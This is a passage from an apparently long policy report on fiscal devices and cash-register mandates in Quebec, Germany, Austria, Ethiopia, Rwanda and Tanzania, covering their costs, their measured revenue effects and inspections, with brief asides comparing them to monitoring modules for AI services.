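The study measures the effect of the whole policy and can't separate the module's effect from those of the bills, the publicity and the inspections. The estimates also depend on which businesses the restaurants are compared with. When Boyer and d'Astous added bars, which did not need modules until 2016, as a further comparison group, the estimated rise in sales grew to $57,000 and the estimated rise in wages roughly doubled. The paper contradicts itself on closures, reporting both that fewer restaurants left the market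 and that an additional 2.5% did.

Their main estimate of the tax gain is $242 million a year, made up of $103 million in sales tax, $87 million in employees' income tax and social contributions, and $52 million in employers' payroll taxes. With bars in the comparison, the total is $462 million. These calculations are rough. The sales-tax part does not subtract the tax that restaurants could reclaim on the extra purchases they declared, and Boyer and d'Astous consider the employees' part an upper bound because many low-paid workers owe no income tax. The two researchers compare the gain with a one-time cost of $37 million, which covers only the price of the devices. But even the government's full budget of $117.5 million is less than half of one year's estimated gain.

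### What inspectors still found

From September 2010 to October 2012, the agency made 15,956 inspections, gave 1,433 warnings and served 3,765 statements of offence, or nearly one for every four inspections. Of these statements, 52% were for failing to give the customer a bill with the required information, giving a bill that did not come from a module, or failing to keep records properly. The agency reported these three offences together, so the share for missing bills alone is unknown.

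In one operation in the Côte-Nord region, Revenu Québec made 278 inspections and found offences at 73 establishments, mostly missing or improper bills. Some of these were probably mistakes. A bill without a tax number, for example, breaks the rules even if the module recorded the sale. But a missing bill can also be a sign that staff aren't recording some sales, which a seal can't prevent.

The rate of offences varied widely by region. Between April and October 2012, the agency served about 10 statements of offence per 100 inspections in Mauricie, 36 in Montreal and 66 in Outaouais. Inspectors may have chosen their targets differently in each region, so these figures don't show where restaurants were most honest.

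Early fines were small. They totalled $1,335,400 for 2,200 convictions, or about $600 each, whereas a restaurant that hid $37,000 in sales would have kept roughly $5,500 in sales tax alone. Some later fines were much larger. Revenu Québec announced fines totalling $91,600 for two adjoining Montreal restaurants and their managers, who admitted that between 2014 and 2016 they had failed to enter payments promptly in the module and had printed some bills more than once. It also reported $315,000 in fines for two restaurants and their operators in another case, for offences that included manipulating records and failing to produce bills with a module.

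Test purchases remained important throughout. In the Cour du Québec case *Agence du revenu du Québec c. 9273-6016 Québec inc* (2025), an inspector had made a purchase at a Montreal restaurant in November 2023, then examined the restaurant's module and found no record of it. Canadian Lawyer reports that the court found the restaurant guilty and held that it could not pass its duty to issue a bill on to DoorDash, the delivery platform involved.

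### From a sealed box to certified software

The module was replaced partly because it did not suit electronic commerce or online payment. It was also getting old. The agency had issued three versions, in 2010, 2015 and 2019. It had to maintain the software on its own and find substitutes when parts became unavailable. The modules were also hard to update because they had no internet connection.

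The most urgent problem was that the security certificates in the first two versions would expire on 19 August 2025. After that date, a module would not restart after a power loss or any other shutdown. This affected about 32,000 devices, or 80% of those in use, in some 18,000 establishments. Anyone who requires a module inside an AI service would face the same choice when the module expires or fails, between stopping the service and letting it run without monitoring.

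The replacement uses restaurant sales software certified by Revenu Québec instead of a sealed box. The software continuously sends transactions to the WEB-SRM, a government cloud service that validates and stores the data before passing them to the agency. Quebec had already used this system for taxis and other paid passenger transport since 2021. Certification now covers more of the restaurant's own system than it did when any register could be attached to a standard module, but the record leaves the premises almost at once. Restaurants no longer have to send monthly summaries, and inspectors no longer have to copy data from a device.

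Customers can now check a sale without an inspector present. Each bill carries a QR code that opens a summary on a web page. When a customer views the summary, the system sends it to the agency, which can compare it with the restaurant's data. This still depends on the customer getting a bill and scanning it.

The change began in November 2023, and restaurants had until 31 May 2025 to complete it. Under Revenu Québec's *Summary of the Exemption Granted by the Minister Respecting Restaurant Establishments* (2025), restaurants with a signed contract for the new software could keep using a module until 31 August if the installer could not come sooner. The certificates expired 12 days before that date, so a power cut in late August could have left a restaurant with an older module unable to print a legal bill.

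The government had paid for the first modules in existing restaurants, but restaurants paid most of the cost of the new system. The agency estimated $87.55 million in initial costs and $17.4 million a year in software subscriptions. It expected 35% of the establishments with modules to already have compatible equipment and pay nothing to adapt it. The other 65% would pay about $6,000 each in the first year: $4,000 for equipment, $800 for installation and $1,200 for the subscription. The government set aside only $3 million in compensation, for restaurants that had bought new modules between November 2019 and September 2024.

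On paper, savings offset most of these costs and reduced the initial net cost to $13.95 million. But $64 million of the savings came from not replacing the 32,000 expiring modules at $2,000 each, an expense restaurants would have faced only because the mandate required them to have a module.

The subscriptions may also cost more than the agency expected. In a letter to the finance minister, the small-business federation FCEI (2024) reported that several members were paying $150 to $250 a month for support and updates, or $1,800 to $3,000 a year. It put the possible cost to the whole sector at $40 million to $67 million a year. This estimate assumes that every restaurant pays such fees because of the mandate, but the agency believed about a third already had subscriptions. The federation asked the government to cover the fees or keep the old module.

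## Germany and Austria: certified signing modules and their costs

German law lets shops keep their takings in an open drawer instead of a cash register. But since 2020, any business that uses an electronic register has had to protect it with a certified signing module, known by its German initials as a TSE. The mandate made registers more expensive but left open drawers legal. A government bill would now end the open-drawer option for all but the smallest firms, and the debate over it has produced a detailed set of cost estimates.

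### How the German module works

The module has a security component for signing, a memory, and a standard interface that both the register and the tax inspector use. Some modules are chips plugged into the register, while others run as online services.

When a waiter opens an order, the register sends a new transaction to the module, which records the time and assigns the next transaction number, say 501. When the guest pays 25 euros, the register sends the amount taxed at each rate and the payment method. The module adds the finishing time and the next value of a second counter, which goes up with every signature. It then signs all of this with a key that never leaves the module, stores a copy, and returns the transaction number, the times and the signature for the register to print on the receipt.

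An inspector can arrive unannounced and ask for two exports: the module's signed records and the register's own, more detailed records, which follow a standard format set by the tax administration. The inspector can then check that the signatures are valid, that the two sets agree, and that a receipt from an earlier test purchase appears in both. If the owner has deleted record 501, the numbers jump from 500 to 502. The counters therefore reveal deletions, as a hash chain does in other systems.

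Numbering a transaction when it opens, rather than when the guest pays, is useful in restaurants. If a waiter enters an order so that the kitchen will cook it, then drops it before the bill, the record shows a transaction that was never properly finished. Orders taken only on paper leave no such record.

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certifies the module against technical guidelines and protection profiles, which are published lists of the threats a type of product must withstand. As in Sweden, the certificate does not cover the register, so it does not protect against under-recording.

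The new bill addresses this weakness through criminal law. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht* (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2026), the finance ministry's draft of June 2026, would make it an offence to use either of two kinds of program in a register. One kind alters data after the register has recorded it. The other fails to pass data straight to the signing module, which defeats the mandate without altering the certified module itself. Advertising or selling either kind would also be an offence, and each offence would carry a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

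Neither the certificate nor the offence helps when staff don't use the register, because no program is involved. Inspectors then have to rely on test purchases and the other checks that Swedish officials use.

### Certificates that expire before the register does

A register lasts about six years for tax purposes, but the module's certificate is usually valid for only five, so many owners will have to replace the module while the register still works. The finance ministry wants firms to report each replacement within a month. It expects each report to take half an hour, so the paperwork alone would cost €42.6 million for 2.2 million registers, or about €8.5 million a year.

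The ministry and business disagree about how easily the rest of the system can be updated. The bill would replace paper receipts with digital ones, which the ministry expects shops to offer mainly as a QR code on the customer's screen. The ministry's estimate assumes that suppliers and large chains will reprogram about 750 register systems centrally, at some €18,700 each, or €14 million in total. This assumption seems reasonable for the roughly 27% of tills that are already cloud-based, meaning that the supplier runs the software on its own servers.

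It is less convincing for butchers' scales that double as tills. Six business associations, led by the chambers of commerce, objected to the ministry's revised draft in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht* (DIHK, 2026). They report that a technician has to convert each scale on site, for around €350, and that some scales can't be converted. European rules on weighing equipment currently allow these scales to issue only paper receipts, so butchers could face two incompatible legal duties until the EU's Court of Justice clarifies the point.

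The associations also note that the tax administration is rewriting the standard export format. A shop that buys its first register for the start of the mandate may get one built for the old version and soon have to pay for an update. They ask for a delay of at least a year so that the mandate and the new format take effect together. The request is sensible, and the ministry would lose little except time. The format change also shows the limits of certifying only a small, stable component. The signing module may stay as the BSI approved it while the data it signs and the files inspectors read keep changing.

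In an AI service, a regulator would have to decide which of the provider's many updates could affect what reaches the module.

### Austria's version

Austria requires a business to use a cash register if its annual turnover is above €15,000 and more than €7,500 of that comes in cash or by card. Since April 2017, each register has had to work with a signature unit, often a chip card, that signs every receipt.

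The Austrian design puts more of the evidence on the customer's receipt. Each receipt has a machine-readable code containing signed data. These include a fingerprint of the previous receipt, which makes the records a hash chain, and an encrypted running total of everything the register has recorded. The tax office has the key to decrypt the total. If an official buys a coffee on Monday when the total is €40,000 and another on Friday when it is €43,000, the register recorded €3,000 in between. The official can compare that with the number of customers before asking to see the books.

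Austria paid firms €200 per register when the mandate began and let them deduct the full purchase price in the first year. German associations are now asking for a special depreciation rule too.

### The bill to end the open drawer

The first German draft would have required cash registers from 2027. By August the ministry had moved the start to 2028 and kept its main cost estimates. The cabinet adopted the bill on 23 September (beck-aktuell, *Maßnahme gegen Steuerhinterziehung*, 2026). It covers businesses with annual turnover above €100,000, but exempts those with less than €12,000 in cash sales. Farms selling their own produce and honesty boxes on pick-your-own fields may also be exempted.

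In early November the bill was still before the Bundestag, the lower house (Hesse 2026, *Bundesregierung legt Gesetzentwurf zur digitalen Bonpflicht vor*). The house held its first debate that month. The retailers' association used the occasion to demand an end to the general duty to issue receipts (*Handelsverband kritisiert digitale Bonpflicht und fordert Abschaffung der allgemeinen Belegausgabepflicht*, 2026).

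Committees of the Bundesrat, which represents the states, recommended lowering the threshold from €100,000 to €25,000, which would cover many more small traders (Dobler, *Kassenpflicht*, 2026). But in early December the chamber asked that firms be free to keep issuing paper receipts after 2028 (BISCHOFF Steuerberatung, *Gesetz zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht*, 2026).

The finance ministry counts 2.2 million registers and about 114,000 open drawers, or about 5% of all tills, and assumes that businesses will buy 114,800 new registers. It argues that open drawers make it easier to declare too little and harder for officials to discover or prove it, especially in trades that handle a lot of cash. The ministry says a register with a signing module would "significantly" raise the risk of detection. The draft does not estimate how much tax the drawers are costing or how much the bill would recover.

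DIHK and the other associations complain that the ministry does not explain where its counts come from. They also ask how many of the cash drawers belong to firms above the threshold. In the draft, the ministry seems to assume that a register will replace every drawer, although a stall with a turnover of €60,000 could keep its drawer. The ministry has probably overstated the bill's cost on this point.

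### More registers or more inspectors

Germany's Federal Court of Audit recommended in May 2025 that the tax authorities strengthen their unannounced register inspections. The associations cite this advice in opposing the bill. They calculate that a dishonest business can expect an inspection once in 150 years at most. At that rate, a shop that hides sales for a decade has about a 6% chance of being inspected during that time. The legislature had aimed to inspect 2.4% of businesses a year, or each one about every 42 years, but the tax offices have fallen far short of that.

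This is the associations' best argument. Quebec's mandate, with its frequent inspections, had a more lasting effect than Sweden's. The ministry overlooks the obvious alternative of more inspections when it claims there is "no alternative" to the bill, and its list of administrative costs includes no additional inspectors.

However, the Court's advice is not an argument against registers, and an inspector can achieve little when a trader keeps cash in an open drawer instead. Current law exempts traders who sell goods for cash to many unknown customers from recording each sale, so an official who buys a sausage at such a stall has no individual record to look for. The bill removes this exemption for any firm that must have a register. The official could then buy the sausage, ask for the export and check whether it includes the sale. More registers would therefore make each inspection more informative,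 and firms would have more reason to use their registers if inspections were more frequent.

The associations are less persuasive on receipts. They accepted a register duty only on condition that the government abolish the general duty to issue receipts, as the coalition had promised. They argue that inspectors don't need receipts because they can see every sale booked in the register. But unbooked sales don't appear there, and customers' receipts give inspectors something to check the register against, as in Quebec. The associations would have a better case if they said that almost nobody collects the receipts, so shops print them for no purpose.

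They were right about the turnover threshold. The August draft based the duty on total turnover, so a workshop that sends invoices for nearly all its work would have needed a register just for a few cash customers. The exemption for cash sales below €12,000 resolves much of this problem. They also disliked having to wait for a separate regulation to learn about other exemptions. The ministry had circulated a discussion draft of that regulation alongside the bill, as the tax advisers' association mentions in DStV's *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht nebst Kassenpflicht-Ausnahmeverordnung*. But a discussion draft gives a shopkeeper little certainty before buying equipment.

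The deadlines are also awkward. A firm that crosses the turnover threshold in 2027 would need a register on 1 January 2028, when it may not yet know its turnover for 2027. In later years the deadline would be 1 April, close to Easter. The associations suggest 1 July.

A business without a register could be fined up to €25,000, and one that fails to issue a receipt up to €5,000. The associations support the new offence for manipulation software but worry that these fines will fall on honest firms that make formal mistakes. In Sweden, many fees had nothing to do with hidden sales, which suggests the concern is fair.

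### What a register costs

The two sides' figures for a single register differ by a factor of six.

| Item | Finance ministry | DIHK and the other associations |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary register | €575 | About €3,500, or up to €6,500 with scales |
| Cloud-based register | €500 for a tablet and set-up | Too low, and omits a cash drawer and card reader |
| Licence for a cloud-based register | €20–30 a month | €30–40 a month |
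| Signing module | €93 a year, shared by two or three registers | No rival figure |
| Support for a stationary register | €200 a year | No rival figure |
| Staff training | Not counted | At least €2.2 million in total |
| Customer display for digital receipts | Few firms need to buy one | About €500 each |

The ministry searched online, found basic registers from about €400 and chose €575 as an average. The associations asked their members what they had spent under the earlier law that introduced the signing modules. Those members presumably included larger firms with more demanding needs, whereas a business that has used only a cash drawer until now probably needs just a simple register. The median Swedish firm spent around €1,800 at the 2012 exchange rate, which is between the two German figures. The ministry's figure looks too low to cover a working installation, while the associations'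 figure looks too high for a very small business such as a fruit stall.

The ministry notes that a cloud-based register needs a mobile printer costing at least €250, but it leaves the printers out of its total. For 31,000 registers, they would add nearly €8 million. The ministry also assumes that an average of two and a half registers will share each signing module, which is doubtful for businesses with only one register. If each new register needed its own module, the annual fees would be €10.7 million instead of €4.3 million.

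The associations also miscalculate the cost of inspections. They assume that each inspection occupies two employees for an hour at €60 each, but their total of €165,312 a year includes the cost of only one.

The ministry estimates that the register duty would cost businesses €63.7 million once and €30.3 million a year. But it expects the bill as a whole to save them €88.9 million a year, because digital receipts would save €130 million in paper and printing. It puts the cost of storing digital receipts at €92,000 a year nationwide. This assumes that 77 million people each make two purchases a week, producing 8 billion receipts a year, and that storing and retrieving a million receipts costs €11.50.

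DIHK and its partners reply that many shops will have to buy the digital receipts from an outside supplier for a monthly fee. Even a fee of €5 a month for each of the 2.2 million registers would cost €132 million a year and wipe out the entire saving. Customers also keep their right under civil law to ask for a paper receipt, so many shops will still need a printer.

The costs to government are the least certain. The finance ministry expects the states to spend €557,000 on adapting their computer systems and €125,000 a year on extra entries in a register of trade offences. For the federal government, the June draft gives one-off costs of €5.8 million and annual costs of €5.3 million in one place, but its summary table has a question mark and a dash, with a note for the justice ministry to supply the missing amount.

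### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

Extra tax revenue alone does not show that a mandate is worthwhile, because most of that revenue is money moving from a shopkeeper to the state. Waseem, in the review of digital tax enforcement, gives a test that allows for this:

welfare change = (φ − 1) × extra revenue − φ × administrative cost − compliance cost

Here φ is the value of one unit of public money. It is usually above 1 because raising that unit through another tax would discourage some work or trade, costing the economy more than one unit. When a café pays €100 more in tax, the state's gain is worth φ × €100, but the café loses €100, so the net gain is only (φ − 1) × €100. Administrative costs are also multiplied by φ because they are paid from public money, while firms' compliance costs are counted at face value.

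If φ is 1.3, extra revenue is 100 and administration costs 5, the revenue contributes 30 and the administration subtracts 6.5, leaving 23.5. Society is then better off by 3.5 if firms spend 20 on complying, but worse off by 1.5 if they spend 25, even though the treasury gains 95. Whether a mandate is worth having can therefore depend on the disputed price of a cash register.

Judging the German bill by this test requires an estimate of the revenue, but the test can still show how much revenue the register duty would need to break even. If the ministry's purchase costs are spread over a register's six-year life and added to the annual costs, firms pay about €41 million a year. With φ at 1.3 and administration costs left out, the duty breaks even if it brings in about €136 million a year, or some €1,200 for each new register. If a stationary register costs €3,500, as the associations report,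 the break-even revenue doubles to about €273 million, or €2,400 per register.

Suppose the tax on previously hidden sales totals 30%. For the German duty to pass, a shop with one register and a turnover of €100,000 would then have to report about €4,000 (4%) more in sales each year at the ministry's prices, or about €8,000 (8%) more at the associations'. Sweden achieved a 4% rise only briefly, but Quebec exceeded it for years. An 8% rise is above the main estimates for both. On those precedents, the duty could pass at the lower price if officials follow it up, but would probably fail at the higher one. These sums exclude the savings from digital receipts, which the government could obtain without making anyone give up a cash drawer.

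The burden also depends heavily on the firm's size. A single stationary register with its own module costs about €390 a year at the ministry's prices and €880 at the associations'. That is 0.4% or 0.9% of turnover for a shop at the €100,000 threshold. If parliament adopted the €25,000 threshold, the smallest firms covered would pay 1.6% or 3.5% of turnover, though the exemption for low cash sales might spare some of them.

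In the Pakistani survey that Waseem reports, the relative burden on the smallest firms was even heavier. The survey covered electronic reporting of transactions, not sealed devices, so its percentages don't carry over to signing modules. But under both kinds of mandate, costs are hardly lower for smaller businesses. A high threshold is therefore the cheapest way to limit the harm, but the ministry plans to consider abolishing its threshold when it evaluates the law after five years.

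For a large AI provider, the harder part of the test would be showing the module's benefit, not meeting the compliance cost. A tax authority can at least try to count the money a fiscal device brings in, whereas a log or filter in an AI service would have to be justified by harm that did not happen.

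## Ethiopia, Rwanda, Tanzania and Kenya: fiscal devices and the inspections behind them

Kenya began requiring fiscal devices in 2005, and Ethiopia, Tanzania and Rwanda had all followed by 2013. Estimates of the effect range from a 48% rise in VAT at Ethiopian firms to no lasting rise in Kenya. The gap comes partly from how economists measured the effect and partly from what tax officials did after shops installed the machines.

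### What national VAT totals can reveal

The broadest and most pessimistic evidence comes from Casey and Castro's IMF paper, *Electronic Fiscal Devices (EFDs)* (2015). They asked 37 tax administrations to complete a survey, and 19 did. They also tracked VAT revenue as a share of GDP in eight countries and one Brazilian state for up to three years before and after adoption, and saw no noticeable rise. Chile was a partial exception, but its ratio only returned to its level in the year before adoption. Casey and Castro conclude that the devices can work only as part of a wider strategy in which the tax authority finds out which taxpayers are likely to cheat, and how, and then acts on it.

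All 15 administrations that answered a survey question about remaining risks said that traders avoided using the devices. Seven had heard from traders that the machines did not work properly, and six said that fines were not improving compliance. Most had wanted the devices to supply data for audits, yet none mentioned needing more staff to analyse the new data. Eleven needed more staff for other work, mostly auditing. This makes it harder to attribute any rise in revenue to the devices, because the extra auditors may have produced some of it.

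VAT as a share of GDP is a blunt measure, though. Suppose a country's VAT revenue is 5% of GDP, and the shops that get devices contribute a fifth of it. If the devices make those shops pay 10% more, the ratio rises from 5% to 5.1%. Almost any change in tax policy could hide an effect of that size. Greece cut its standard VAT rate from 18% to 16% in 1988, the year it introduced its devices, and later raised it again. Tanzania took petrol retailers out of VAT. A flat ratio therefore rules out a very large national gain, but the devices may still have raised a useful amount of revenue from the shops that had them.

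Casey and Castro found only one earlier study with a comparison group, by Cardoza (2012) in the Dominican Republic. Firms with fiscal printers increased their reported revenue by 19.6%, compared with 1.0% for firms without them. The authority had first targeted cash-heavy trades, such as supermarkets and restaurants, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Cardoza also reports that non-compliance fell by 14.7 percentage points between 2004 and 2008, but the devices can't explain much of that fall because the programme only began in 2008.

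### Ethiopia: more sales reported, and more costs

Ethiopia's tax authority introduced its fiscal devices in 2008 and extended the requirement in rounds. Each device prints a receipt and sends a record of the sale to the authority's server over the mobile network. By the end of 2014, about 73,000 of the 140,000 firms registered for VAT had one, according to *Building fiscal capacity in developing countries* (Ali, Shifa and colleagues, 2018). Because the rollout took years, economists could compare firms that had devices with firms that did not yet.

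Mascagni, Mengistu and Woldeyes (2021), in *Can ICTs increase tax compliance?*, estimated that getting a machine raised a firm's VAT by 48% and its income tax by at least 12%. These estimates apply only to the firms that adopted machines, not to Ethiopia's total VAT revenue. Using an experiment with letters to taxpayers, the economists also concluded that the increase came mainly from more honest reporting rather than business growth.

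However, firms that reported higher sales also reported higher costs, and tax rose proportionally less than sales. The machine recorded what a firm sold but not what it bought. Suppose a café pays income tax at 30% on its sales minus its costs, and the machine makes it report another 300,000 birr in sales. Its tax rises by 90,000 birr if its reported costs stay the same, but by less if it also reports higher costs.

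| | Reported sales | Reported costs | Tax at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 600,000 | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| After, with the same costs | 900,000 | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| After, with higher costs too | 900,000 | 620,000 | 84,000 |

Reported sales rise by 50% in both cases, but the café pays 90,000 birr more in tax if its reported costs stay the same and only 24,000 birr more if it raises them by 220,000 birr.

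Some of those extra costs may be real, if the café had been leaving wages and ingredients off its books along with the sales, as restaurants in Quebec seem to have done. In that case the correct tax is 84,000 birr, not 150,000. If the café invented the costs, it is now misreporting costs, which the machine does not record, instead of sales. The machine's records are identical in both cases, so an official would have to check the café's suppliers and staff to find out which is true.

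VAT can work in the same way, because a firm deducts the tax it paid on its purchases. But Ali, Shifa and colleagues noted in an earlier study, *Information Technology and Fiscal Capacity in a Developing Country* (2015), that very few Ethiopian firms claimed these deductions. That may be why VAT rose so much more than income tax, where every firm that keeps accounts can deduct its costs.

A monitoring module in an AI service could have the same weakness. If a regulator metered one quantity and relied on the provider's own report of another, the provider could comply fully on the first and adjust what it reported for the second.

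### Three Ethiopian estimates

The 48% figure is the highest of three percentage estimates of the rise in VAT in Ethiopia. Ali and colleagues (2015) estimated a rise of about 22%. They found that it came mainly from firms more likely to have evaded tax before, as one would expect if the machines reduced evasion. The African Development Bank estimated about 32% in a statement quoted in Addis Standard's *Ethiopia reaps rewards of tax policy reform, AfDB research* (2019).

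The Bank's estimate is probably not independent of the 22%. Shimeles, who co-wrote the 2015 study, worked at the Bank, and the same team kept revising its analysis for years. The figures most likely differ because they are based on different periods, comparison firms and statistical methods.

The method matters a great deal here. In the 2018 version of their work, Ali and colleagues paired firms that got machines in 2011 or 2012 with firms that still had none a year later, matching them on past sales, employment, age, trade and location. They then measured VAT on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal percentage changes. Because zero has no logarithm, they first added 1 to every firm's VAT.

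On this scale, a firm whose VAT rises from 8,000 to 12,000 birr moves up by 0.4, while one that goes from nothing to 8,000 moves up by 9. The average rise after adoption was between 2.0 and 3.7, which would be at least a sevenfold increase for a firm already reporting VAT. Most of the rise probably came from firms that started reporting VAT after reporting none. The share of firms reporting any VAT rose by 19 to 37 percentage points compared with the matched firms.

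A firm that reports nothing may be hiding its sales, or it may be closed. Officials install machines in shops that are open or about to open, so some pairs could match a reopening shop with one that stayed shut, even if both had reported zero before. The comparison would then attribute the reopened shop's sales to the machine. This casts doubt on the size of the matched estimates, but less on whether tax payments rose.

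The machines do not appear to have driven firms out of the formal economy. Reported employment rose at firms that adopted them, and Ali and colleagues found no link between adoption and the net number of firms entering a trade or area.

Ethiopian firms responded surprisingly strongly, given that the authority was not making full use of the data. Mascagni and colleagues found that many discrepancies in its records went undetected. Firms may have responded to what they thought the authority could do, since it now had their daily sales figures and failing to issue receipts could bring a long jail term. This deterrent could weaken as traders learn how few discrepancies the authority follows up. The matched comparison covers only about a year after adoption, which is too short to show whether it does.

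The burden on small firms was heavy. A machine cost 5,000 to 13,000 birr (about $250 to $650), while the median VAT-registered firm reported roughly 7,900 birr in VAT a year. The government exempted smaller firms for this reason but gave the others no subsidy. Business associations told Casey and Castro's interviewer that the machines worked only in English and that firms still had to file monthly reports by hand, even though the authority already had the data.

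Sending a business a letter is much cheaper than installing a machine, and may achieve something similar in the short run. *Taxman's Dilemma* (Shimeles, Gurara and Woldeyes, 2017) reports a field experiment in which threatening Ethiopian businesses with an audit reduced evasion significantly, and appealing to their sense of duty worked slightly less well. Rwakenya (2019), in *Electronic cash registers boost Ethiopia's tax revenues, finds bank report*, gives the Bank's figures for such measures as 38% for the audit threat and 32% for moral persuasion. The Bank's estimate for the machines is also 32%, but that is a separate result. The machines are still useful, because a firm that ignores a letter and is never audited will take the next letter less seriously.

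### Rwanda: a 20% rise and a 5.4% effect

Rwanda rolled out its machines unusually fast. The rollout began in March 2013, and by September 2014 the machines were active in 3,943 firms, or 78% of those registered for VAT. The OECD publicised a 20% increase in VAT after their introduction, but the main evaluation, by Eissa and colleagues (2014), found an effect of 5.4%. Steenbergen (2017), who describes the evaluation's results in *Reaping the benefits of Electronic Billing Machines*, writes that the Rwanda Revenue Authority had expected much more.

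The two numbers are compatible because they measure different things. The 20% is how much VAT rose after the machines arrived, whatever the cause. In an economy with 7% growth and 5% inflation, VAT revenue would rise by about 12% a year even if no shop became more honest. The 5.4% is an estimate of the machines' own effect. Eissa and colleagues compared firms with and without machines, using difference-in-differences, as in the Quebec study, and allowed for differences between sectors.

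Steenbergen roughly calculates that perfect compliance would have raised Rwanda's VAT revenue by about 38%, so the machines recovered about a seventh of the missing tax. The gains were largest in construction and computing, where Steenbergen suggests firms could more easily hide their few large transactions. The effect in restaurants and telecoms was indistinguishable from zero. Smaller firms tended to respond more than larger ones, probably because their risk of an audit had previously been low.

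Each firm had to pay about $250 for its machine, while the median firm's VAT bill was $66 a year. Steenbergen writes that the additional VAT exceeds the price of the machine in the fourth year, but this seems to compare the price with the firm's whole VAT bill. A 5.4% increase on $66 is less than $4 a year, so the median firm's machine would take about 70 years to bring in what it cost. Larger firms pay far more VAT, so the mandate as a whole could still have raised more than the machines cost.

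### Shopping for missing receipts

To find out why the effect was so small, the researchers sent people to shops with active machines to make purchases and see whether they got a receipt. This is called mystery shopping, and the results were striking:

| Situation | Visits that produced a receipt | Visits that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper did not ask | 21% | 79% |
| The shopper asked | 63% | 37% |
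| A tax official sat with the shopkeeper | 94% | 6% |

The machines evidently worked, since shopkeepers produced a receipt nearly every time when an official sat beside them. Without an official there, they usually chose not to, and more than a third of visits ended without a receipt even after a direct request. In Sweden's random check of 2012, by contrast, inspectors found about 9% of observed purchases unregistered.

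The exercise was small and counted visits rather than the value of sales. Shopkeepers may be more careful to record large sales, and some may declare sales on their tax returns that never went through the machine. Steenbergen's suggestion that firms could be hiding up to 80% of their sales is therefore an upper limit.

The Rwanda Revenue Authority also used officials to establish what a shop's honest records look like. In a "benchmark audit", an official sits with the cashier, usually for two days, and makes sure every sale goes through the machine. If the shop averages 60 receipts a day during the audit but only 25 the following week, the authority has a reason to return. Without this benchmark, a shop that leaves out most of its sales can look normal if most shops in its trade do the same.

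Benchmark audits are expensive, and two days may not be typical of a shop's business. Mystery shoppers can visit as many as 30 firms a day, but each visit is only a brief sample. Steenbergen recommends combining the methods. Officials would set the benchmark, software would flag shops that fall below it, and mystery shoppers would visit those shops first. This sounds right for an authority with few auditors, though Steenbergen was describing a plan that had no results yet.

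Fines were another weak point. A firm that did not issue a receipt owed ten times the evaded VAT for a first offence and twenty times for a second. If the fine covers only the sale an official witnessed, a firm still profits from hiding sales unless officials catch roughly one in ten of them. A third offence could close the business for 30 days, but the authority was reluctant to impose such a severe penalty. Steenbergen proposes fines larger than the existing ones but less severe than closure.

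A regulator could test directly for under-recording by mystery shopping at an AI provider, sending requests through ordinary customer accounts and checking whether the module recorded them. As in Rwanda, the result would mean little if the firm could recognise the official.

### Receipts for sales that never happened

The machines also created a market in false receipts. A firm that wants to claim more purchases needs documents to support them, and a receipt from a certified machine is very convincing. In 2016, Rwanda uncovered 25 firms selling such receipts, in a case worth 6.8 billion francs (about $8.5 million). In Kenya, business associations described "briefcase" companies that existed to sell fiscal invoices. This market is linked to the problem in Ethiopia, because firms gain more from claiming false costs when they are under pressure to report their sales honestly.

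Steenbergen expects computers to catch many false receipts by comparing the seller's records with the buyer's. But this fails against the collusion Waseem warns about, where the seller issues a proper invoice for goods that do not exist, the buyer claims the VAT back, and the seller disappears without paying the VAT it owes. A comparison will still catch a buyer who alters an amount, but it takes an audit to establish that the goods do not exist.

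The Rwandan authority was also slow to use the data the machines sent. Each receipt arrived as a long string of text, and programmers had to write code to separate and classify the entries before anyone could look for suspicious prices or items taxed at the wrong rate. Shopkeepers can describe items however they like, so the same soft drink may appear under several spellings and in more than one language. Many tax authorities with such machines look only at the totals. A regulator would need to settle the log format before collecting logs from several AI providers.

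Later research suggests that the data are more useful when auditors use them. Kotsogiannis and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Waseem, found that electronic invoicing in Rwanda had a fairly modest direct effect on compliance on its own, but raised VAT payments by an average of about $32,000 per firm when combined with audits. That is almost 500 times the median firm's yearly VAT bill in the earlier evaluation, so the audited firms must have been much larger than usual. The figure can't be extrapolated to every firm in Rwanda, but it does suggest that auditors with good records are very productive.

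### Tanzania: inspections assigned at random

Tanzania first required ordinary cash registers in 2002, and VAT revenue rose for about three years before the growth stalled. The government then required fiscal devices connected to the mobile network and reimbursed firms for their first device. It planned for every VAT-registered firm to start at once, but an election and other delays pushed effective operation back to January 2011.

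According to figures from Casey and Castro's survey, the tax authority had projected revenue of about 20 times the cost of introducing the devices, but it reported an early return of 1.8 times. Even that may overstate the devices' effect, because other reforms were under way at the same time.

Bachas and Manang (2025) tested whether inspections would help. *Randomized Inspections and Information Campaigns*, a project page from EDI, a research programme on economic development and institutions, describes the design of their pilot in the Arusha region. The tax authority inspected shops chosen at random, which put pressure on sellers. To encourage customers to ask for receipts, a separate public campaign told people that claiming a receipt and paying tax were civic duties.

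The Swedish study assigned inspection visits at random, which avoids the selection problem, so a later difference in sales between inspected shops and the others can reasonably be attributed to the inspections.

Waseem reports a small effect. Recorded daily sales rose by about 2% and the number of receipts by 4%, and the information campaign had no effect without inspections. A shop that had been issuing 100 receipts a day for a total of 1,000,000 shillings would now issue 104 for a total of 1,020,000. The four additional receipts would average 5,000 shillings, half as much as the others. Both estimates have margins of error, but they are consistent with inspected shops recording more of their small sales without revealing many large ones.

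Waseem concludes that many businesses will use the devices consistently only if they expect officials to catch and punish them when they don't. The experiment supports this, though a 2% gain also implies that a surprise inspection did not make most shops much more afraid of getting caught. More frequent visits or larger penalties might have had a greater effect, but the pilot does not establish this.

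The campaign's failure seems to conflict with the evidence from Ethiopia, where moral appeals did raise tax payments. One difference is that the Ethiopian appeals were addressed to particular businesses, while the campaign was aimed at the general public. An owner who gets a message from the tax authority learns that the authority knows the business exists and may be watching it, which the owner would not learn from a public campaign.

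The results also appear to conflict on firm size, with gains concentrated among larger firms in Tanzania but a stronger response from smaller firms in Rwanda. However, the Rwandan evaluation measured the effect of getting a machine, while the Tanzanian experiment measured the effect of inspecting shops that should already have been using one. A very small shop may start to declare something when it first gets a machine, then have little more to declare when an inspector comes.

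### What customers gain from a receipt

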